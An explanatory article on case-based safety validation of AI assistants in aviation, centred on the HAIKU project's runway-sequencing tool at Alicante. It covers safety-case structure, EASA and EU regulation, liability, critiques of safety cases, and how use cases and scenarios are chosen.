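# Case-based safety validation of AI assistants in aviation

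## What case-based validation is and where it comes from

Case-based safety validation is a way of judging whether an AI-based assistant is safe enough to help pilots, air traffic controllers or airport staff. Developers and safety specialists choose a few applications, test each one in selected situations, and explain in writing why the results support a claim of acceptable safety. European aviation research relies on the method partly because such assistants have almost no service record. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij report in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (2026) that the only AI-based systems so far in operational use in cockpits or air traffic control rooms are tools for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as weather prediction.

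One of the prototypes is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which the European Union research project HAIKU developed for the control tower at Alicante Airport in Spain. Alicante has a single runway, and the tower controller decides the order in which arriving and departing aircraft use it. ISA continuously calculates an order and displays it as numbers on the controller's electronic flight strips, the on-screen labels for each aircraft.

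In a worked example from Stroeve and colleagues, a Ryanair flight is due to land, then KLM321 to take off, then BAW412 to land. BAW412 approaches faster than expected, leaving too little time for KLM321 to depart between the two landings. If nobody acts, BAW412 may have to go around (break off its landing and climb away) and KLM321 may have to abort its take-off. ISA moves BAW412 up to second place. The changed numbers blink for ten seconds, a magenta box marks the change, and a line of text explains that the aircraft is approaching too fast. If the controller agrees, BAW412 lands first. To reject the change, the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off by radio, and the display returns to the old order. If the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the strips.

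Only part of ISA is machine learning. A model estimates how many seconds remain until each arrival lands. The developers trained it on about 1,000 hours of simulated Alicante traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. Conventional optimisation software then works out the order, and another module writes the explanations in layers. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* (Venditti, Minaskan Karabid and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which controllers can query the text step by step for more detail.

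Accurate landing times are not enough to show that ISA is safe. The outcome also depends on the controller, who may miss a change in the landing order even when the estimate is correct, or overrule a wrong estimate before it does harm. Stroeve and colleagues argue more generally that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system, because the system's effect depends on the other equipment, the people, their procedures and the conditions of the day. Anyone who vouches for ISA's safety therefore has to state what it is for and who uses it, work out what could go wrong, test it, and explain why the results are sufficient.

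### Three meanings of "case"

The word "case" has three meanings in the literature. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A use case is one application of an assistant, with its users, tasks and setting. A scenario is one concrete situation in which people try the assistant, and researchers often publish these trials as "case studies".

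ISA's use case is advising licensed tower controllers at Alicante on runway order. In one scenario that Stroeve and colleagues construct for this use case, an arriving aircraft is first in the sequence and a departing aircraft waits at the runway entrance. ISA calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and changes the order. At that moment an event near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. The controller looks back at the display, hesitates, and then clears the departure for take-off as the display indicates. By then the arrival is close, and its crew go around. The landing estimate may have been right, and the hesitation alone used up the margin, or the estimate may have been wrong from the start, for instance because the training data did not capture the actual wind.

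The safety case sits above both. A claim that ISA is acceptably safe at Alicante would need a supporting claim that missed sequence changes do not lead to runway collisions, and trials of this scenario would be part of the evidence. Each trial covers only one situation, but the claim applies whenever the tool is switched on, so the written argument has to explain why these scenarios were chosen over others, how closely the simulator resembles the tower, and under what limits the claim holds. Successful trials without such an argument are not a safety case. An argument written for Alicante would not carry over to an airport with two runways, because that is a different use case. For autonomous systems generally, the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* makes "a compelling safety case" a condition of justified confidence and offers a process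 for generating the evidence during development.

### Verification, validation and reliability

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of actual use. One early requirement for ISA was that it should suggest at most the next three aircraft to use the runway. An engineer can verify this with a screen and a set of test inputs, but finding out whether three is the right number for a busy controller requires validation.

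ISA's landing-time model might match simulated landing times to the second, and so pass any specification based on the simulator, but still work poorly in a real tower. Stroeve and colleagues note that the training set may lack some wind conditions and aircraft with unusual speed profiles, such as military aircraft.

In practice, projects blur the distinction. One of HAIKU's "validation objectives" for ISA requires the display to show explanations when the sequence changes, which a tester could confirm without checking whether the explanations helped anyone. A companion objective, that explanations appear with minimum delay and in a depth suited to the user, needs a controller's judgement.

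Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. For ISA, one measure would be the probability that it gets through a thousand sequence changes in ordinary Alicante traffic without displaying an unsafe order. Meeting a specification or satisfying a group of controllers does not establish that probability. The assessment by Stroeve and colleagues was mainly qualitative, and they leave estimating the probability of a runway incursion (an aircraft on the runway when it should not be there) to future computer modelling.

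### From reactors and oil platforms to control towers

Safety cases developed in industries where a single failure can kill many people and there are few failures to learn from. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Britain introduced a licensing regime that required the operator of a nuclear site to justify the plant's safety to an inspectorate. The operator, who knows the plant best, still makes the argument, and the regulator challenges it.

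Safety cases spread to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory in British waters.

Air traffic management adopted safety cases for changes to its own services. In a well-known example, EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental air traffic organisation, produced a safety case in 2001, before European states reduced the vertical separation between aircraft at cruising heights from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. Aircraft certification mostly kept to a different tradition, in which manufacturers show compliance with airworthiness requirements and recognised standards. HAIKU built assistants for both the tower, where safety cases are an established practice, and the cockpit, where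 showing compliance is more usual.

The nuclear industry also met, a generation early, a difficulty that AI assistants now raise. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, reported for a study group advising on British nuclear safety that it had often proved difficult and expensive to demonstrate, at the time of licensing, that software would be dependable enough. They traced much of the trouble to the discontinuous nature of digital logic. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next one along, so successful tests support only limited claims about future behaviour. (The technique behind ISA's landing-time model, XGBoost, normally combines many decision trees, and its output moves in jumps too.)

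Littlewood and colleagues also judged that conformity with the standards of the time could not by itself confirm that a system was fit for its purpose, which is the main reason for wanting an argument about the particular system. They added that a safety case that satisfied one British industry might not be acceptable in another, for reasons that still needed investigation. The method's use in the nuclear industry is therefore weak support for a safety case in aviation.

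### The HAIKU project

HAIKU stands for "Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety". The project ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2025 and cost €8,181,688 in total, of which the European Union contributed €5,778,939, according to its entry under that name in TRIMIS, the European Commission's transport research database. The consortium had 15 partners, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the Commission's research results service. They included human factors specialists, technology suppliers and organisations that would use the assistants. Staff of Deep Blue, an Italian human factors consultancy, and Skyway, a Spanish provider of tower services, worked on ISA.

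The project aimed to build prototype assistants and to find out what relationship between human and AI suits each application, what makes an assistant explainable, and how people can best teach it. It was also meant to produce new methods for assuring safety. CORDIS's *AI Digital Assistants for aviation safety* describes the planned use cases as "controlled experiments with high operational relevance". By this description, each use case is both an application and a trial of it.

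HAIKU's documents use the term "SHS case". In the list of project reports in CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, SHS stands for safety, human factors and security, which the project intended to treat in one joint case. One listed report is titled "Validation of the SHS case-based approach in case studies". The first "case" in that title means an argument, and the second means a trial. The project set out to validate the method, and evidence that the method is workable does not yet show that ISA, or any other assistant, is safe.

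### How much authority, and how mature

Descriptions of these assistants often use two scales. One comes from the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which grades AI applications by how much authority they take over from people. At level 1A, the human decides everything and machine learning supports the work. At 1B, the system also supports the human's decisions. At 2A, it proposes a specific solution and carries it out under the human's direction. At 2B, it selects solutions and acts on them while the human supervises and can override it. At 3A, it makes all decisions within a predefined scope, and the human only supervises and occasionally intervenes. At 3B, no human can intervene.

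EASA calls level 2A cooperation and level 2B collaboration. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a cooperating system as one that helps the user reach the user's own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, and need not share the user's picture of the situation. A collaborating system works with the user towards a joint goal, shares that picture, and can renegotiate strategy and tasks as events unfold. People can plausibly regard AI up to 2A as more of the familiar kind of automation. Kirwan suggests this may stop being true between 2A and 2B, since no civil aviation system today shares tasks and negotiates on its own initiative. The difference also matters for a safety case, because analysts can write down who does what and examine each step for failures when the division of tasks is fixed, but must also examine how the division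 might change if it can shift in mid-flight.

ISA counts as 2A, but it is close to the boundary of that category because it treats the controller's silence as acceptance. As Kirwan describes it, ISA puts a change into effect after a short time if the controller does nothing. The change affects only the displayed order, and no aircraft moves until the controller speaks to its crew, so the controller formally keeps full authority. In the distraction scenario, however, the controller reads the new order off the display and clears the aircraft accordingly.

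The other scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), originated at NASA and runs from 1 to 9. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research. At level 4 developers test components in a laboratory, at level 5 they test them in a relevant environment, and at level 6 they demonstrate a prototype in such an environment. At level 7 they move the prototype into real operations. A system at level 8 is finished and qualified, and one at level 9 has a record of successful use. Approval by a certifying authority comes mainly at level 8. ISA completed level 5. Controllers then worked with it in a high-fidelity tower simulator, but their sessions led to further design recommendations, and Stroeve and colleagues conclude that it has not yet reached level 6. It has not gone into operation at Alicante.

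HAIKU's six use cases, with the levels that Stroeve and colleagues assign to them, were these:

| Use case | User | Task | EASA level | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single pilot | Recover from a startling event, such as a lightning strike | 1B | 5 |
| 2 | Flight crew | Choose another airport when the destination becomes unavailable | 2A/2B | 4 |
| 3 | Urban air traffic coordinator | Coordinate drones and sky taxis over a city | 3A | 2 |
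| 4 (ISA) | Tower controller | Order arrivals and departures on a single runway | 2A | 5–6 |
| 5 | Safety staff at London Luton Airport | Draw safety lessons from incident data | 1A | 7 |
| 6 | Airport passengers | Avoid airborne infection, with advice from a chatbot | 1A | 6 |

These descriptions changed during the project. The periodic report for 2022 to early 2024 describes use case 4 as help with "routine and repetitive tasks for aircraft on approach", which is broader than ordering a runway sequence. Because a safety case holds for a stated use, a change like this would require revisiting the argument.

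In the table, assistants with more authority tend to be less mature. The two with the least authority, the Luton dashboard and the passenger chatbot, came closest to entering service. The urban traffic coordinator, the only one at level 3, stopped at TRL 2 and contained no working AI. It was tested with a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. HAIKU's researchers could therefore learn how people might respond to such a system, but not how often a real one would go wrong.

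## The written argument and the rules it must meet

A safety case arranges its claims as a tree. The top claim is about the whole system, for example that the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is acceptably safe for ordering traffic at Alicante. The context defines this claim by specifying the software version, the airport, the controllers and their training, the range of weather and traffic, and the standard for "acceptably safe". Narrower sub-claims sit below it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, a hazard analysis or a service record. Engineers usually draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, or in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation from the London consultancy Adelard.

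The links between levels need their own support. HAIKU's hazard analysis of ISA covered normal use, shift handover and a go-around. An author might split the top claim into these three situations, but the split works only if they cover everything that matters. Stroeve and colleagues list declared fuel emergencies, hijacks and possibly military activity as conditions that the project had not yet analysed for ISA, so this split would leave a gap. Similarly, a link from simulator results to a claim about the real tower holds only if the simulator is enough like the tower. In recent versions of Adelard's notation, authors state such conditions as "side-claims" and defend them like any other claim.

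Two recommendations from Littlewood and colleagues for nuclear software apply directly to an AI assistant. The safety case should justify how the designers divided responsibilities between computers, people and conventional hardware. It should also be robust to the changes that the system will need during its life. Stroeve and colleagues already recommend one such change to ISA, which is to rebuild its landing-time model with data from real operations. Evidence about the old model would then support the new one only where the safety case's author can show that the difference between them does not matter.

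### One branch for the tower tool

One sub-claim in a case for ISA would be that the controller catches a wrong sequence in time. A "wrong sequence" is an order that would leave too little time between two aircraft using the runway. "In time" means while the controller can still hold the departing aircraft, or send the arriving one around, with a safe margin.

Suppose ISA predicts that an arrival will land in 120 seconds when it will really land in 90, and that the departing aircraft needs 70 seconds to line up and leave the runway. The displayed order seems to have 50 seconds to spare but has only 20. A distracted controller who hesitates for 25 seconds before giving the clearance has used up the margin without knowing it. More generally, the controller catches the error in time if

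*time to notice + time to decide + time for the crew to respond < time available*.

Four narrower claims have to hold for that to happen:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Position for ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Other information would reveal the error | Analysis of what radar, radio and the view from the tower show for each kind of error | The hazard analysis names some cues, such as an aircraft's speed; ISA gives no estimate of its own uncertainty |
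| The controller notices it, even when busy and used to correct advice | Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong sequences, including sessions after long use | Not yet tested |
| Enough time remains | Measured reaction times of controllers and crews, set against aircraft spacing | Computer modelling proposed |
| The correction works | Trials of held departures and go-arounds with ISA running | A workshop has examined go-arounds |

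The branch currently fails at the second row. Stroeve and colleagues state that controllers' detection of ISA's errors has yet to be tested, and they recommend including erroneous advice in future simulations. Favourable opinions from controllers cannot replace this test, because a controller who misses an error won't know to report it.

Even good results for each row would need careful combination. The probability that a wrong sequence gets past the controller is

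*P(wrong sequence) × P(controller misses it, given that it is wrong)*.

An author can't safely use the controller's miss rate in ordinary traffic for the second term, because the conditions that mislead ISA, such as unusual winds or an aircraft with an odd speed profile, may also mislead the controller. Both may also depend on the same radar data. Littlewood and colleagues gave a related warning that when two different programs back each other up, claims that their failures are statistically independent deserve great caution. A controller and a program differ more than two programs do, but the author still has to show how far their errors coincide.

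The designers could also change the system, and with it the argument, by adding a simple conventional program that checks each new sequence against the aircraft's distances and speeds and blocks any sequence with too little spacing. The case would then depend less on the controller's vigilance and more on software that engineers can verify by established methods, although the checker would still need sound radar data.

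### HAIKU's joint case for safety, human factors and security

HAIKU planned its SHS case in four stages, which appear in CORDIS's list of the project's reports. D7.1 was to review regulations, industry standards and best practice in safety, human factors and security, along with the legal framework for each part of aviation in the project. D7.2 was then to set out "Acceptable Means of Compliance" for the use cases. In European aviation, these are non-binding methods, published by the regulator, for showing that a product or organisation meets a binding rule. HAIKU could therefore propose such methods, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would have to adopt them.

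D7.3 was to report how the method performed on the use cases. The use-case owners were to receive interim findings at months 12 and 24 to guide the design. A final guidance document was to recommend ways to bring AI into performance-based regulation, which specifies the required result but not how to achieve it. The document was also to include the outcome of consultations with policymakers and regulators. These summaries describe only the planned contents of the reports, so they do not show whether the plan succeeded.

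According to the project's periodic report on CORDIS, by month 18 (February 2024) HAIKU had delivered first versions of D7.1, D7.2 and D7.3, and was updating or due to update the first two. It had assessed use case 1, the assistant for a startled pilot, and use case 6, the airport chatbot. This first round therefore left out the assistants with more authority, such as ISA and the flight-rerouting tool.

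For the human factors part, Kirwan et al. took HURID, a set of assessment methods from an earlier EU project called SAFEMODE, and adapted it to teams of people and AI. The later work includes a list of 165 human factors requirements. Other planned reports would supply different branches of a case. One covers the accuracy of each AI model and what to do if its performance is unacceptable, such as retraining it or collecting new data.

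The three subjects should be treated together because an attacker who falsified an aircraft's position could cause ISA to display a wrong sequence and also corrupt the radar picture that the controller would use to check it. The first row of the table above would then fail for a security reason. The subjects can also conflict. Stroeve and colleagues point out that a security measure may harm safety if it hides information that operators need.

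Security nevertheless seems to be the least developed part for ISA. Stroeve and colleagues left it out of the seven areas they assessed, and noted in their safety review that nobody had yet evaluated it. A tower operator could not skip that evaluation today. According to Akyurek (2026) in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, EU rules known as Part-IS have applied to air navigation service providers since 22 February 2026. These providers must identify and reduce information security risks that could affect safety, and connect this work to their existing safety management.

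### European aviation rules

European law already requires something close to a safety case for air traffic control. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that changes its people, procedures or equipment must give a complete, documented and valid argument that the service will meet and continue to meet its safety criteria. Introducing ISA at Alicante would be such a change. The certification specifications for the cockpit include one on human factors in flight deck design.

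Neither set of rules was written for machine learning. EASA's main attempt to fill the gap is a concept paper for machine learning applications at levels 1 and 2, which reached Issue 2 in 2024. This non-binding guidance contains numbered objectives and anticipated ways of meeting them, in areas such as safety assessment, explainability, human factors and the assurance of training data. The applicant also has to define the system's operating conditions, which supply much of the context for a safety case.

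Objectives of this kind can become weaker when a project turns them into tests. In one example from Stroeve and colleagues, EASA's objective HF-28 is that a system should tolerate user errors. HAIKU's version for ISA requires the tool to adjust to manual inputs and continue recommending a sequence. Since most manual inputs are sound decisions, ISA could pass that test without any user error occurring. HAIKU's objective that the display show explanations is also weaker than EASA's, which calls for a "clear and unambiguous form". A case that cited the test results as compliance with EASA's wording would need an extra claim to cover the difference.

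The most distinctive part of the guidance is "learning assurance", a development process for trained models. EASA worked on it with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of AI-based avionics. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that the two finished a ten-month study in May 2021 that covered every step of a "W-shaped" process. Conventional software development is often drawn as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for learning, in which engineers specify and check the data, train the model, verify it, and verify it again after converting it to run on the intended hardware.

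EASA has since started to turn the guidance into rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual parts of aviation. EASA also released a new version of the concept paper in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems. Developers can already design for the expected rules, but they cannot claim compliance until the rules are final.

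CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, and that its safety would be assessed continuously once it was in service.

Research projects typically develop an idea to technology readiness level 6 before certification becomes urgent, and by then changes are expensive. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a project that tried to bring certification objectives into early design. They compared EASA's guidance with the project handbook of SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, and wrote preliminary guidelines for closing the gaps. They found no standard method for matching certification objectives to successive stages of AI development. Developers of an early prototype might therefore concentrate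 on data quality and explanations and postpone questions about robustness or what happens when the system degrades. The project's toolbox has no methods for learning assurance, so they refer readers to EASA and other work for those.

### The AI Act and language models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that serve as safety components of products. It applies them directly to products such as toys and lifts, subject to exceptions that lawmakers agreed in 2026. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI safety components covered by aviation law, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

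Stroeve and colleagues explain that this instruction covers airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The requirements concern risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISA's developers would therefore meet them mainly through EASA's rules rather than through a separate approval under the Act.

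The Act's timetable has also changed. The provisional agreement of May 2026 set new dates for high-risk systems of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (CoinGeek, *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The progress of EASA's own rules matters more for aviation than either date.

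Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that EU law currently rules out large language models for safety-critical systems because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The text of the EU AI Act does not support this. Its list of prohibited practices includes social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, but not the use of language models in safety-critical systems. According to its preamble, general-purpose AI systems may be components of high-risk systems.

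The practical obstacle Kirwan describes remains. A developer who wanted a language model to advise pilots would have to show that it is accurate and robust enough, and aviation has no settled method for doing so. Better models or methods could provide this evidence without a change in the law. HAIKU used a small language model to answer questions in the Luton safety dashboard, where the model has no direct role in controlling aircraft.

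### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan of work and sets no certification requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA is taking an incremental approach so that experience with simpler, less critical uses can guide later ones.

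Stroeve and colleagues' assessment method makes the same distinction and covers only frozen systems, because a system that changes in operation has no stable configuration to assess. An early requirement for ISA was that controllers should give it feedback for "continuous learning and adjustment". If ISA updated itself in service to meet that requirement, the method would not cover it.

Detailed engineering practice is to come from a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. They have worked on it since 2019, and it was still a draft in 2025. A 2021 EUROCAE analysis, summarised by Stroeve and colleagues, found that existing standards may be inadequate because they lack methods for verifying datasets, assume a different development cycle, and rely on tracing requirements through to the finished product. An engineer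 can usually link a section of conventional code to the requirement it implements, but few of the many learned values in a trained model correspond to any single requirement.

### Regulators' views of three assistants

SafeTeam, an EU project that overlapped with HAIKU, asked regulators to examine three prototypes. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) presents the views of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and its Spanish counterpart, AESA. The regulators assessed the prototypes during development, and the developers adopted some of their recommendations.

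The first prototype forecasts traffic complexity to help en route controllers. The UK authority noted that national regulators have no dedicated approval route for tools that only advise. The service provider would validate and approve such a tool within its own safety management system, so the quality of the provider's argument is especially important. Certification becomes a higher priority once a tool goes beyond advice and takes a primary role in safety-critical work. The prototype could not detect a gradual decline in its forecasts and seemed to give no measure of uncertainty. It also did not account for procedural differences between regions, such as London and Scottish airspace.

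The second warns airline pilots that their approach to landing is likely to become unstable. Its developers trained it on Airbus A320 data from particular airlines and airports. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to respond, so the warning would be nice to have but would not change their first decision. The regulators questioned whether the model would work for other aircraft and airports. A safety case would also have to address the pilots' objection, because if the warning adds little safety, even a small distraction might outweigh that benefit.

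For the third, AESA examined a tool that estimates the probability of a mid-air collision for planned drone flights. The tool relies on signals that aircraft transmit, so it cannot account for aircraft that transmit none. It marks areas without receiver coverage as "unknown risk", and AESA was concerned that users might read those areas as safe. AESA recommended minimum data standards and a lightweight approval process for digital safety tools. It also classed the tool as high-risk under the AI Act's provisions on critical infrastructure, which is doubtful because the relevant annex lists road traffic, digital infrastructure and certain utilities, but not air traffic.

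The study concluded that it would be "premature" to take a regulatory position on prototypes at this level of maturity, and that a formal review should come closer to live trials. Its comments can serve as a list of questions a future case must answer, but they do not amount to approval of any of the three tools.

### Who is liable for bad advice

The UK authority also identified what the SafeTeam Consortium calls a liability gap. If an assistant's advice contributes to an incident, no rule clearly divides responsibility among the developer, the service provider and the controller. Liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision.

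Stroeve and colleagues explored the same problem for ISA in an analysis they call speculative. They set aside two relatively simple situations, one in which the AI makes a serious error that the controller cannot override, and one in which the controller makes an error without using the AI. The harder situations arise when the controller follows wrong advice or rejects advice that would have been safer. Because ISA leaves the controller in command, a court could find the controller liable in both.

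They think this might be unfair when the tool encourages reliance. If ISA is usually right, and the airport schedules more traffic because of it, most controllers will come to depend on it. Aviation's principle of "just culture" protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes that a colleague in the same position would probably have made. Confusing explanations, a poor display or training that never shows the AI failing would also shift some responsibility away from the controller. Adjusting ISA to each controller's preferences could shift responsibility back, for example if a controller had chosen smaller margins before an accident.

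An assessor asked a director of the air traffic organisation that helped to develop ISA 40 questions based on an imagined near-collision on the runway. The director expected to relieve the controller, suspend the AI and preserve its logs. The answers were largely reassuring, but they described what the organisation intends to do, since it does not yet use AI of this kind. In the overall assessment, responsibility and liability were the two areas that might still be unacceptable for the final prototype. Stroeve and colleagues recommend mock legal cases, so that lawyers can test these arguments before a real accident.

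### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Investigators may read a safety case more critically after an accident than anyone did before it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, prepared mainly by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 concluded that careful work on the case would have exposed the fire hazard and prevented the loss. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after more than thirty years of service, and the exercise became paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

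Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees a general weakness behind such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret unclear results in its favour. She argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

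HAIKU's work on ISA gives some reason for concern. Three controllers, the tool's product owner and two human factors specialists spent a day looking for ways the tool could fail. Stroeve and colleagues report that the controllers and the product owner finished the session confident that they could compensate for the failures and maintain safety. Yet the same session produced a recommendation to test whether controllers would notice wrong advice, which nobody had yet measured.

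Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) by keeping the structured argument but making doubts an explicit part of it. A reviewer adds a "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false or a step in the reasoning might not hold. The author must then refute the doubt with evidence, change the system or the claim, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting the risk. The goal is a case in which no known doubt would change the decision if it proved correct.

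A defeater for ISA might read: "After months of correct advice, controllers stop checking the sequence." Simulator sessions with planted errors could refute it if the participants had used the tool for long enough. If participants missed the errors, the developers could add an independent check or narrow the claim to occasional use, which the controllers suggested as a way to maintain their skills.

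This is a good answer to Leveson's objection only if someone has the knowledge and the incentive to raise serious doubts. An author working alone could fill a case with weak doubts and refute them all. The Nimrod case also shows that appointing an independent reviewer is not enough if the reviewer does not examine the evidence.

Stroeve and colleagues already record some doubt in their assessment by giving an area several ratings when the evidence is unclear. They rated the safety of ISA's first prototype as possibly acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. For the final prototype, they dropped "unacceptable", although they still listed undetected sequencing errors as an uncertain threat. They present these ratings as illustrations of the method. In a real safety case, a reviewer should not accept the removal of "unacceptable" until the planted-error trials have taken place.

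## How use cases and scenarios are chosen

Before trials begin, a case-based validation project chooses which applications to study and which situations to test each one in. The choice of applications limits what the project can conclude about AI assistants in general, and the choice of situations limits what a safety case can claim about any one assistant. Trials take a lot of work, so projects usually test only a few scenarios. For example, Stroeve and colleagues put the effort at 90 days for eight people to simulate ISA, the Alicante tower tool, with controllers.

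### From 17 concepts to six use cases

During its first 18 months, HAIKU developed 17 concepts for intelligent assistants in four areas: cockpits, air traffic management, urban air mobility (drones and sky taxis over cities) and airports. Its six use cases cover the same four areas. The project's periodic report on CORDIS does not link the use cases to the concepts or give criteria for choosing either. The summary of the concepts report, in the list of project reports on CORDIS, mentions each assistant's purpose, expected benefits and design principles, but not how the concepts or use cases were selected.

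The HAIKU project's six use cases were probably chosen before its work began, since all of them appear in Linköping University's *HAIKU*, a web page that describes that work in the future tense. The university was to lead the urban traffic case, with support from the Swedish air navigation provider LFV, and to build on two systems it already had, UTM City and SOMA-AI. The partners' existing systems and expertise therefore seem to have shaped the choice.

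HAIKU's six use cases cover the field unevenly. The project's description on CORDIS lists the intended users as airline pilots, urban air mobility, remotely piloted drones, remote towers and air traffic controllers. The use cases added airport passengers and safety staff, but none serves the controllers who handle aircraft between airports.

Researchers who later worked with some of the six use cases did give reasons for their selection. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) used the four cases set in cockpits and traffic control, and called them a "reasonable testbed" because the AI's autonomy varied among them. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan dropped the urban traffic coordinator and kept the other three because they were more team-oriented.

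Stroeve and colleagues needed a single case and chose ISA after ruling out the other candidates. The urban coordinator contained no working AI, and the safety dashboard and the passenger chatbot had too little authority to test the assessment method thoroughly. The assistant for a startled pilot assumed single-pilot operation, which is not current practice and would have added uncertainty. Parts of the re-routing assistant were commercially confidential. ISA had a very realistic simulator, licensed controllers and senior managers who were closely involved.

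These reasons are sensible, but they favour projects with open, helpful developers. A method that works on those projects might work less well with a supplier that keeps its design secret.

### What a chosen case can support

Social scientists have long had to generalize from a few cases. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, accept that researchers choose cases based on time, money, expertise and access, but point out that these reasons do not show why one case is better evidence than another. Researchers who choose this way should at least compare their cases with the rest of the population afterwards.

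A small sample can be unrepresentative even when it is chosen at random. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population with values between 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.5. When each sample contained 1,000 cases, the sample means had a standard deviation of about 0.009. With five cases each, it was about 0.128, which implies that roughly a third of the small samples averaged below 0.37 or above 0.63. A project that chose a few use cases at random could easily end up with mostly one kind, such as airport dashboards.

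*A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* is more favourable to random sampling. It compares nine selection methods by simulation and finds that random sampling is among the three that generally do best at estimating causal effects. The other two are choosing diverse cases and choosing "influential" ones, which have an unusually large effect on the overall estimate. The two findings are compatible, because a method can do better than others on average and still produce a poor sample on a particular draw.

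Most projects with few cases choose deliberately. Four types of case matter most for AI assistants:

| Type of case | What the researcher looks for | What the result can support | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits a known general pattern | An explanation of how the pattern arises in similar cases | An advisory tool for a licensed controller |
| Diverse | Several cases that span the range of some feature | A claim that a finding holds across the range, though not how common each part of it is | Assistants from EASA level 1A to 3A |
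| Extreme | A case far from the average | A discovery about what can happen at the edge, though not about usual performance | The urban traffic coordinator |
| Critical | A case in which a claim is especially likely, or unlikely, to hold | A conclusion about easier or harder cases | ISA, as an easy test of an assessment method |

The critical case supports the strongest inference from a single example. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues, against the common view, that researchers can generalise from one case. It gives the example of a clinic that investigated whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers by studying one workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the damage occurred even there, it was likely to occur in less careful workplaces too, but finding no damage would have shown little about those workplaces.

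ISA can serve as a critical case in the same way. It is relatively easy to assess because the airport has one runway, the users hold licences, and the controller keeps full authority. If a method can't assess ISA, it will probably also fail with an assistant that negotiates with a flight crew. Success with ISA is weaker evidence that the method will work for harder assistants, because they have features that ISA lacks.

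HAIKU's six use cases come closest to a diverse set, since their authority runs from level 1A to 3A. They can show that people can apply one method across that range. They are less useful for explaining differences, because the assistants with more authority were also less mature. If the method worked badly on the urban coordinator, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was its higher authority or its lower maturity. Seawright and Gerring's "most similar" design avoids this problem by comparing cases that differ in one respect. For ISA, researchers could compare the present version, which treats silence as acceptance, with one that requires the controller to click "accept".

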